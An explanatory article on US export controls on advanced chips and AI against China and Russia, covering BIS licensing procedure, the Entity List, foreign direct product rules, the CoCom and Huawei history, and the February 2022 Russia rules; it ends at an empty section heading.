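# Export controls in the US-China AI competition and against Russia

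## What an export control is and who runs it

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending a listed item abroad, or any item intended for a listed use or user. Most trade is not subject to these controls. They cover goods with military value, today largely "dual-use" goods such as machine tools, navigation units and computer chips, which both civilian and military buyers want. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules on dual-use goods. These rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

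Since 2022 the US government has used those rules for two large campaigns. The first began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and aims to cut off the Russian arms industry's supply of electronics. The second began in October 2022 and aims to slow China's progress in advanced chips and artificial intelligence. The campaigns differ considerably in target and method, but they rely on the same statute, licensing procedure and legal theory for applying American law to a factory in Taiwan.

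### The statute and its neighbours

The statute is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. Its statement of policy, reproduced on govinfo, the government's publishing site, permits export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only so far as they are necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or to further foreign policy or meet international obligations. The foreign policy ground is broad, and much of the later argument about the proper uses of chip controls depends on it. The operative section, also on govinfo, covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a foreign country, whether an American or a foreigner makes them. Another clause,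 in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 50*, requires the President to seek matching controls from other governments.

ECRA also frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for example, prolonged the suspension of an earlier rule and took effect on 9 November 2026, the day it was published. In it, BIS said it had not considered the comments it had already received on the earlier rule. Acting this quickly gives buyers no time to stockpile, but it also means exporters often find mistakes in a rule after they have to comply with it.

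Other US agencies also run export controls. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defence articles under separate regulations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department license exports of reactor equipment and nuclear technology. *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes items that those agencies exclusively control, but warns exporters that some transactions fall under more than one programme.

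People most often confuse export controls with financial sanctions. Sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, apply to persons and their money. American banks freeze the target's assets, and Americans may not deal with it at all. Export controls apply to items, so a Chinese company under export restrictions can keep an American bank account, sell to American customers and buy anything the EAR does not cover. The two systems have also treated subsidiaries differently. OFAC's restrictions extend to any company in which its targets hold 50 percent or more, while BIS has traditionally restricted only the parties named on its lists and not their legally separate, unlisted subsidiaries. BIS adopted an ownership test modeled on OFAC's in September 2025 and then suspended it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The suspension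 now runs to 10 January 2027.

Export controls attach to items, so they have been hard to apply to services. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, BIS used to treat renting out computing capacity as outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS changed that position in November 2026, at least for advanced AI chips.

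Tariffs and investment screening are less like export controls. A tariff is a tax on incoming goods, and anyone who pays it may import them. Investment screening deals with ownership. An interagency committee chaired by Treasury reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and a newer Treasury programme limits American investment in Chinese chip and AI firms. Governments also combine these tools. In its November 2026 rule, for example, BIS listed import restrictions among the measures it might take against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls.

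### One order, step by step

Suppose a locally owned data-centre operator in Malaysia orders a thousand AI accelerators, the specialised processors used to train AI models, from an American supplier with a warehouse in California. The supplier has to settle several matters before shipping them.

The first step is to establish jurisdiction, meaning whether the goods are "subject to the EAR". Everything physically in the United States is, and so is every item of American origin anywhere in the world. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an exporter needs a licence. BIS says this twice in the same part, but press accounts often miss it.

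The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type: A for finished goods, B for production and test equipment, D for software, E for technology, meaning know-how. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS has changed the thresholds for 3A090 several times. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99, which needs a licence only for certain destinations, users or uses. Exporters normally classify their own goods, but they can ask BIS if they are unsure. *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers licensing procedure, gives BIS 14 days to answer.

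The same chip may need a licence for export to one country but not to another. BIS enforced no licence requirement on exports of this class of chip to Malaysia until 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with an unacceptable risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule also restored the requirement for countries in BIS's Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). China is in D:5. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

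The supplier must then look at who is buying and why. If the Malaysian operator had an American parent, the new country requirement would not apply, provided the supplier reported the sale. If the parent were in Shanghai, the supplier would need a licence wherever the chips were going, because BIS goes by where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The supplier must also check the buyer against the government's lists and ask how the chips will be used. It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide computing power above a set amount to Chinese companies. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

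Our supplier needs a licence and applies through BIS's electronic system. Within nine days, BIS must check the classification, ask for any missing papers, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. The regulation requires BIS to decide cases without referral "to the maximum extent possible", but lets the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review any application they wish. Defense mainly reviews national security and regional stability items, which include advanced chips. Energy mainly reviews nuclear items, and State reviews almost every category. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis. If a department doesn't send a properly reasoned recommendation within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection.

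If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees, and at each rung the losing department has five days to appeal.

| Stage | Who decides or acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the departments | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
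| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Head of dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to the 90 days within which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. Real cases can take much longer, because the clock stops for questions to the applicant, negotiation over conditions, checks on the buyer by American officials abroad, requests for assurances from the buyer's government, and consultation with allies. Even the fixed limits are somewhat flexible. The regulation allows the Operating Committee's chair 14 days, while BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes 14 days as the average.

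Reviewers assess a licence application under the review policy that BIS has attached to the control. These policies range from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial. The November 2026 rule prescribes case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A government can open or close a market by changing the review policy, even if it leaves the licence requirement in place.

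When BIS intends to deny a licence, it must tell the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and what changes might get the application approved. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. It is harder to check what happens to the thousand chips once they are in Malaysia, since everything so far has depended on documents the buyer supplied.

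### The Entity List and its committee

Some recipients can trigger a licence requirement wherever they are, and the Entity List gives the public notice of them (BIS, 2008). Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can list anyone acting, or at significant risk of acting, contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, as well as any address that presents a high risk of diversion. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. For most listed companies, all items subject to the EAR need a licence and BIS usually refuses applications, so a listing can cut a firm off from ordinary American components that would not otherwise be controlled.

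The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets a majority add an entry but requires a unanimous vote to remove or modify one, so any single department can keep a company on the list.

The veto can be overridden on appeal. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, in a private reprint by CustomsMobile, requires the committee to vote within 30 days of a proposal unless it unanimously agrees to wait. A dissatisfied department can then appeal through the same process used for licence disputes, where a majority is enough at the higher levels. If Commerce wanted to delist a company and Energy refused, Commerce could appeal to the Advisory Committee and win by majority, leaving Energy to appeal further. The final appeal is to the President, who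 decides alone.

A listed company can petition for removal. The same committee decides the petition under the same voting rule, and the regulations do not allow an administrative appeal. The committee is also supposed to review the list on its own initiative, every year according to BIS, and check that names, addresses and affiliates are still correct. Instead of listing a party publicly, the committee can choose to have Commerce send a private letter.

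### Goods made outside the United States

American law easily covered the accelerators in the example because they were in California. But most advanced chips are made in Asia, and a supplier could ship them straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. American law can still cover such goods based on either the American parts they contain or the American technology used to make them.

The rule on parts goes by the Latin tag *de minimis*. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR when American content takes up more than a set share of its value: 25 percent for most destinations, and 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a short list of countries under terrorism designations or embargoes, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS gives the formula as

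share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign product) × 100

with both values at fair market prices. The word "controlled" does much of the work here. Only those American parts count that would themselves need a licence to go to the country in question, and the calculation ignores licence requirements that arise from who the buyer is.

A German company might sell a measuring instrument for $200,000 that contains $60,000 of American parts, of which only $36,000 worth would need a licence to go to China. Those controlled parts make up 18 percent of the price, which is below the 25 percent ceiling for China, so the EAR does not apply to the shipment. If a redesign raises the controlled parts to $54,000, the share becomes 27 percent and the whole instrument, including its German components, is subject to the EAR. Even the first version would be subject to the EAR if it were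 going to Iran, where the ceiling is lower and the controlled share is probably higher, because many more American parts need a licence to go there. Whether the German company then needs a licence depends on the finished instrument's classification and destination, as it would for goods from California.

A manufacturer close to the minimum share of American content can avoid the controls by buying fewer American parts. BIS has removed that minimum for the most sensitive goods. There is no minimum for foreign products with most kinds of American military components when they go to countries under a US arms embargo. The same is true of specified chipmaking machines that contain an American chip, if they are going to one of those countries or Macau and no exclusion applies.

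The foreign direct product rule covers goods that counting American parts would miss. A Taiwanese factory can use American machines to build a chip designed with American software, and the finished chip may contain no American components. Its American share is then zero, because the formula excludes technology used to design or produce the goods. Under the rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. It is enough for one "major component" of the plant to be such a product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

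Each version of the rule combines a product test with a test of destination, user or use. Under the advanced computing version, the accelerators in the Malaysian order pass the product test because they meet the description in entry 3A090 and come from a Taiwanese foundry where at least one essential machine derives from listed American chipmaking technology. They also pass the destination test, which in this version covers the whole world. The chips are therefore subject to the EAR while still at the Taiwanese factory, and the supplier needs the same licence to send them to Malaysia as it would if they shipped from California. If a German company with no Chinese or other restricted parent ordered the same chips for its own use, they would still be subject to the EAR, but the destination would not trigger a licence requirement, because BIS has rescinded the worldwide one.

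As of August 2026 the regulations held eleven such rules, with separate ones for satellites, military goods, Russia, Iran, supercomputers in China and several groups on the Entity List, including the one BIS created for Huawei. The November rule deleted one of the eleven, on the weights of AI models. The rule for chipmaking equipment goes furthest in one respect, because it covers a listed foreign machine just because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American technology, if the machine is going to China or another embargoed country. Since nearly every chip plant uses some American tool, few modern machines would fall outside this rule. BIS can also inform a company that particular foreign goods are subject to the EAR, either by letter or orally with written notice to follow within two working days.

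Foreign governments may not tolerate this, and one provision makes an exception for those that impose their own controls. It removes the minimum share of American content needed for US controls to apply to one class of lithography machine bound for advanced chip production, unless the country of first export controls that machine itself. A footnote records that Japan put such equipment on its control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

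### Where the chips come from, and why AI needs them

These rules are effective because a few companies in a few countries supply whole stages of chipmaking. Such a stage is called a chokepoint because the governments that regulate its suppliers can cut others off.

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design advanced chips but own no factories. Their engineers use specialised design software, a market dominated by the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and by Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with American roots. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, followed by Samsung and Intel.

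The foundry prints the circuit onto silicon layer by layer using lithography, which projects a pattern with light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. ASML and Nikon of Japan make the older immersion machines. Between printing steps, other tools deposit, etch and inspect material on the wafer. American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan are strong in these tools. ASML relies on an American subsidiary in San Diego for its light sources.

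An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have supplied nearly all of it. The last stage, packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC leads there as well. BIS defines chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging.

The United States is strongest in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking tools. Foreign companies lead in lithography and leading-edge manufacturing, and make most high-bandwidth memory. Through the foreign direct product rule, the United States in effect uses its position in tools and software to claim control over stages where its own firms are weak. That claim lasts only as long as factories have no good substitute for the American inputs.

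AI training depends on these chips because it involves multiplying large tables of numbers again and again to adjust a model's parameters, the numerical values that make it up. A large model has billions of parameters or more. The multiplications can run side by side, so a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units does them far faster than an ordinary one. The processor also needs special memory to supply data quickly enough to keep those units busy. Developers of the largest models link many thousands of these processors and run them for weeks or months. A developer with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them, but this takes extra electricity, networking and engineering effort, and the extra amount grows with the size of the model.

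Chips are also the easiest ingredient to control. Published research, whether in a journal or on an open website, falls outside the EAR, so a paper describing a new training method can go to any country the day it appears. Trained models are files, and since November 2026 their weights have had no control entry of their own. An accelerator chip, however, must be made in one of a handful of factories and shipped to a building with enough power to run it.

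## From the Cold War to Huawei, 1949 to 2021

The United States and its allies were withholding civilian technology for military reasons some seventy years before the AI chip rules. In the early 1950s NATO decided to rely on better equipment rather than match the Soviet bloc in soldiers and tanks. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls this a "force multiplier" strategy. The strategy committed the alliance to controlling dual-use goods as well as arms.

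### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. CoCom was not based on a treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement in which members adopted rules unanimously and each enforced them under its own law. They kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and argued mostly about the industrial list. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

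At first the United States could use aid to hold the group together. The Battle Act threatened to end aid to any ally that sold embargoed goods to communist countries. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States never carried out the threat, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the law had worked or officials had simply avoided a quarrel.

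Any CoCom member could block another's sale of an embargoed item. Companies asked for one-off exceptions, and in 1977 CoCom turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States objected in 30 of those cases. About half of all requests came from the United States, because American firms led the world in computers. European officials complained less about CoCom's purpose than about American delays, which some suspected were meant to help American competitors.

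The worst known breach began when a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB sought machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers, which are quieter and so make submarines harder to track. CoCom members had agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, supplied four nine-axis machines under an April 1981 deal worth $17.4 million. Each could shape a propeller thirty feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for another $10.7 million.

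Both companies had export approvals. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese trade ministry that the nine-axis machines were a simpler model for a civilian plant, and Kongsberg had given Norwegian officials a matching story. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Accounts differ on how the deal was discovered. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged it wrote to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale.

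Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, which mostly shows that nobody could measure it. A submarine's noise also depends on its engines and hull, and the first two machines were in place only by December 1983. But even the lowest estimate is more than thirty times what the Soviet Union paid Toshiba Machine.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court later convicted the company and two executives, but only for parts and software sent after the machine sales. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sales themselves had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba imports. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) reports that American companies lobbied against the ban because they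 feared losing millions. The trade act of 1988 limited the ban to the two subsidiaries involved. Japan and Norway tightened their laws, according to declassified American talking points (CIA, 1987).

### Looser rules after 1991

CoCom dissolved in March 1994, after its members lost their common adversary. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 and includes Russia. The Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) declares that the group is not directed against any state. Members agree by consensus on a list of goods to control, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale. If one refuses, the others can still approve a sale of the same item to the same buyer, though for the more sensitive goods they must report the approval within 60 days.

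A CoCom member could veto another member's sale, while a Wassenaar member can veto only changes to the list of controlled items. The veto over list changes became a problem after Russia, a Wassenaar member, invaded Ukraine. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russian vetoes have led a growing number of countries and the EU to adopt their own controls.

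China benefited from the looser rules well before that. In 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a Chinese research institute a machine for making the specialised semiconductors used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought a similar machine from Aixtron of Germany. American diplomats protested, but Germany had broken no rule. The case appears in *Export Controls* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, which found that the United States was the only Wassenaar member worried about China buying chipmaking equipment.

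Officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments told GAO's auditors that the United States tried to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best in the world. No regulation mentioned this goal, and when the auditors reported it, the departments denied that it was policy. Commerce's comments nevertheless acknowledged limiting certain exports to equipment two generations old. The effort was failing, as GAO put the Chinese lag at between seven and ten years in 1986 and at two years or less by 2002.

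GAO blamed foreign competition, but it also found that American agencies weren't doing the work the practice required. Commerce had not completed a study since 1987 of which machines China could buy elsewhere. Licences for chipmaking equipment set conditions on what the buyer could make and for whom, but American officials in China had not checked a single machine in five years. Between 1997 and 2000, reviewers denied only 0.4 percent of equipment applications by value. GAO (2008) later found that China's factories had kept improving but were still one generation behind.

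The Obama administration concluded that the government was trying to control too much. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), Defense Secretary Robert Gates recalled tracking technology transfers for the CIA in the 1980s, when the control list was so long that analysts spent their time on goods sold at Radio Shack. He said the government was still reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to EU and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent. He wanted stricter controls on fewer items, an idea usually quoted as "higher fences around fewer items", and proposed a single control list, licensing agency, enforcement coordinator and computer system.

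The administration moved many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Congress never created the proposed single agency, so several departments still review the same application. The reform was also based on the assumption that the dangerous items were few and identifiable by their military use. The cases that followed concerned ordinary commercial chips and two Chinese telecoms companies.

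### ZTE and the Huawei listing

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had been shipping American-made goods to Iran and North Korea. It pleaded guilty in March 2017 and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The penalties included a seven-year ban on receiving anything subject to the EAR, which BIS agreed to suspend as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. BIS activated the ban in April 2018 because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and had paid them bonuses.

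ZTE depended on Qualcomm processors and other American components, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States, and BIS lifted the ban in July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban in the defence bill that came to include the Export Control Reform Act, but the final text left that provision out. The episode showed both governments that the United States could quickly halt a large Chinese manufacturer's operations, and that a president might give up the penalty in negotiations.

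Huawei was a bigger target, as the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment and the seller of 240 million smartphones in 2019. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences. The official reason was an American indictment accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. The administration also feared that China could use Huawei's 5G networks to spy, and Trump suggested that a trade deal might settle the matter.

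The listing hurt Huawei's phones abroad, since Google could no longer license its apps for new models. It had much less effect on Huawei's chip supply, because a chip made in Taiwan with less than 25 percent controlled American content was still outside the EAR. Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, kept sending designs to TSMC, which earned about 14 percent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei. American chipmakers also found ways to keep selling to Huawei. Micron, for example, resumed some shipments within weeks, after its lawyers concluded they were legal. BIS issued temporary licences to keep existing networks running, and Huawei used the time to stockpile.

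American officials had run into the same threshold with ASML. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the company to ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had audited the machine in the hope of claiming jurisdiction but could not find enough American content. American officials lobbied the Dutch government instead, and gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on the risks when he visited Washington in July 2019. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. Withholding the licence has probably constrained Chinese chipmaking more than any American listing of the period, and it depended on the consent of one allied government.

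### The 2020 rules, step by step

Washington did not need other governments' consent to restrict Huawei. On 15 May 2020, BIS amended the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign factories working for the company.

The rule covered, for example, a phone processor that HiSilicon designed and TSMC manufactured. It applied to chips made from the designs of companies marked by a footnote on the Entity List, and HiSilicon's entry now carried that footnote. It also required that at least one essential machine in the plant be the direct product of American technology or software in one of sixteen classifications. Nearly every chip plant in the world met this condition, because several of the classifications cover everyday know-how that Americans can normally send to China without a licence. Finally, the manufacturer had to know that the chip was going to Huawei or another marked affiliate, as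 TSMC obviously did. The processor was therefore subject to the EAR, and TSMC needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Manufacturers could still ship chips already in production on 15 May until 14 September.

Huawei could still buy finished processors that it had not designed from foreign companies such as MediaTek of Taiwan. On 17 August BIS dropped the design test and required a licence whenever a marked Huawei company was a party to the transaction, or when the seller knew the item would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered. BIS also added 38 affiliates, bringing the total to 152.

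| Foreign chip with under 25% controlled US content, from a plant using American tools | Listing, May 2019 | Rule of May 2020 | Rule of August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own design, made by a foundry | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Another company's standard chip, sold to Huawei | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Another company's chip, sold to a screen maker for Huawei's phones | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |

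TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September, which severely damaged its phone business. Huawei had been the world's largest smartphone seller in the second quarter of 2020, but by early 2021 it was no longer among the top five. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its budget brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's annual reports show consumer revenue halving, from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021, and total revenue falling by 29 percent to 637 billion. The sale of Honor accounts for part of that drop. The mobile network equipment business held up far better, since it needs fewer chips and Huawei had stockpiled them.

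HiSilicon lost access to the most advanced factories. TSMC made its last flagship phone processor of the period, the Kirin 9000, before the deadline, and the processor went on sale in October 2020. But Huawei kept its designers and spent over a fifth of its 2021 revenue on research, which enabled it to produce AI chips later. TSMC sold the freed capacity to other customers and still grew.

The ban also allowed exceptions. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for chips that supported only 4G or older networks, and Qualcomm received a licence to sell Huawei 4G processors. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. Companies often ship less than a licence allows, so actual sales were probably lower. Combining broad restrictions with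 selective licences let officials deny Huawei 5G phones without cutting off all of its American suppliers' income from the company.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had published a theory of this kind of power in the summer of 2019, shortly after the Huawei listing. Their article, *Weaponized Interdependence*, starts from the observation that global networks do not spread evenly. New users tend to join the hubs that already have the most users, so money, data and components end up passing through a few central points. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

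Farrell and Newman's main examples were finance and the internet. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used records from SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, to trace terrorist money. Later, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The United States could monitor a great deal of internet traffic but was much less able to cut countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman attribute the difference to domestic institutions, because a government needs both jurisdiction over a hub and agencies and laws suited to using it.

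The Huawei rules fit the chokepoint effect closely. Chip factories depended on American toolmakers, and BIS had a law and a licensing office it could use to exploit that dependence. The panopticon effect is weaker here. Officials learn who is buying what from licence applications, but only if sellers apply and, as the Toshiba case shows, only if they tell the truth.

One objection is that each use of such power teaches others to work around it. Gates complained in 2010 that European satellite makers were advertising their products as free of American export controls. After 2019 Huawei replaced Google's software with its own, invested in Chinese chip suppliers and began redesigning products to avoid American parts. Other Chinese companies could see that they might be next. Farrell and Newman accepted that targets would try to work around American power, so the disagreement is mainly about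 how fast they can do so and at what cost.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted Huawei. GAO traced the goal of acquiring semiconductor technology to the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that in 2014 Beijing set a target of leading the industry at every stage by 2030. The restrictions changed the incentive for Chinese companies. Huawei had long preferred TSMC to weaker Chinese foundries, whatever the government wanted, but after September 2020 it had little choice except to help the Chinese ones improve. Huawei replaced its phone software in months, but ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and a country shut out of that technology has to repeat much of the work.

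## The controls imposed on Russia in February 2022

In January 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's borders, American officials threatened to use the rule that had crippled Huawei's phone business against an entire country, mainly to deter an invasion. According to Nakashima and Whalen's *U.S. Threatens Use of Novel Export Control to Damage Russia's Strategic Industries* (2022), a Washington Post report, the targets ranged from artificial intelligence to civilian aerospace. A broader version might also deprive ordinary Russians of some smartphones, tablets and game consoles.

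Washington had few strong measures that it was willing to use. President Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, and a full embargo on Russian oil would have raised fuel prices everywhere. Withholding technology would cost the United States little, because it sold Russia so little. For the same reason, American controls would not have achieved much alone. In *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), the Commerce Department official in charge of export licensing said that the United States supplied about 5 percent of Russia's imports, while the United States and its partners together supplied roughly half.

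Officials could already organise those partners through the new US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which had set up a working group on export controls in September 2021 for routine matters such as comparing licensing practice. Companies told the group that they preferred common controls to American ones, and that US claims of authority over European goods discouraged European firms from working with American suppliers. As the threat to Ukraine grew, Kendler and Treasury colleagues travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin, and her deputy spent the following week in Brussels to settle details. They also held remote talks with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Bloomberg's *Switzerland, Norway Join U.S. Group Limiting Tech for Russia* reports that Commerce spent months on this coordination before the invasion, so that Moscow could not buy from another country what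 the United States refused to sell.

The threat did not deter Russia, which invaded on 24 February. BIS put its new rule into effect the same day.

### What the rule covered

The United States had already limited exports to certain Russian companies and industries after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. BIS also applied a presumption of denial to most internationally controlled goods, because Russia had used chemical weapons to poison its own citizens.

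The first part of the February rule, BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022), required a licence to send Russia anything in Categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List. These categories cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation equipment, marine equipment, and aerospace and propulsion. Many of the less sensitive items, such as parts for civil aircraft, had not needed a licence before. Kendler counted 52 classifications that the United States had controlled only for "anti-terrorism" reasons and now restricted for Russia. The partner countries adopted the same list.

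BIS also adopted a "policy of denial" for licence applications. Kendler described this as more restrictive than a presumption of denial, under which an applicant can try to overcome a likely refusal. BIS kept case-by-case review for a limited group of transactions, including those for flight safety, humanitarian needs, government space cooperation and some Western-owned businesses in Russia. For these, reviewers still had to consider whether the sale would benefit the Russian government or defence sector. Some goods could still be exported without a licence, including journalists' equipment, travellers' baggage, and consumer communication devices for individuals and independent organisations.

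The rest of the rule covered goods made abroad. BIS wrote one foreign direct product rule for the whole of Russia and a stricter one for military end users, meaning the armed forces and the organisations that supply them.

| | Listed goods subject to the EAR | Foreign goods, whole of Russia | Foreign goods, military end users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Categories 3 to 9 | Products of US technology or software in Categories 3 to 9, or of plants that depend on it, except EAR99 goods | Products of listed technology or software in any category, or of plants that depend on it, including most EAR99 goods |
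| What triggers the licence | Shipment to or within Russia | The seller knows the item is going to Russia, or into a controlled product made in or bound for Russia | The seller knows the item will go into something that a marked entity makes, buys or orders |
| Review | Denial, with some cases decided individually | Denial, with some cases decided individually | Denial in all cases |

A Taiwanese foundry might make a chip and send it to Malaysia, where another company builds it into a controlled radio for a Russian customer. The foundry needs a licence for that shipment if it knows where the radio is going. BIS wrote the requirement to cover "any destination" because electronics often pass through several countries during manufacture.

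The military version initially applied to 49 entities. BIS moved 45 of them from an older, narrower list to the Entity List, added two more and revised two existing entries. It marked all 49 with a footnote, as it had done with Huawei's affiliates. If one of these entities ordered an ordinary, unlisted component from a foreign plant that used American production software, the manufacturer would need a licence, which BIS would refuse. The main exclusions were basic food and medicine and some mass-market encryption products.

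BIS estimated that the foreign-product rule for the whole country would bring 2,000 extra license applications a year, compared with 350 for the new requirement on listed goods. A policy of denial makes applying largely pointless, so these figures are a better guide to how much trade BIS expected the rules to cover than to how many sales it meant to approve.

A chipmaker could comply with the Huawei rule by checking its customers against a list of Huawei's affiliates, but the Russia rule required manufacturers around the world to consider whether any customer would send their products on to Russia. Earlier foreign direct product rules had also applied to Russia, but they covered far fewer goods. Kendler said BIS had never before extended the rules to a country in this way.

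### Later additions

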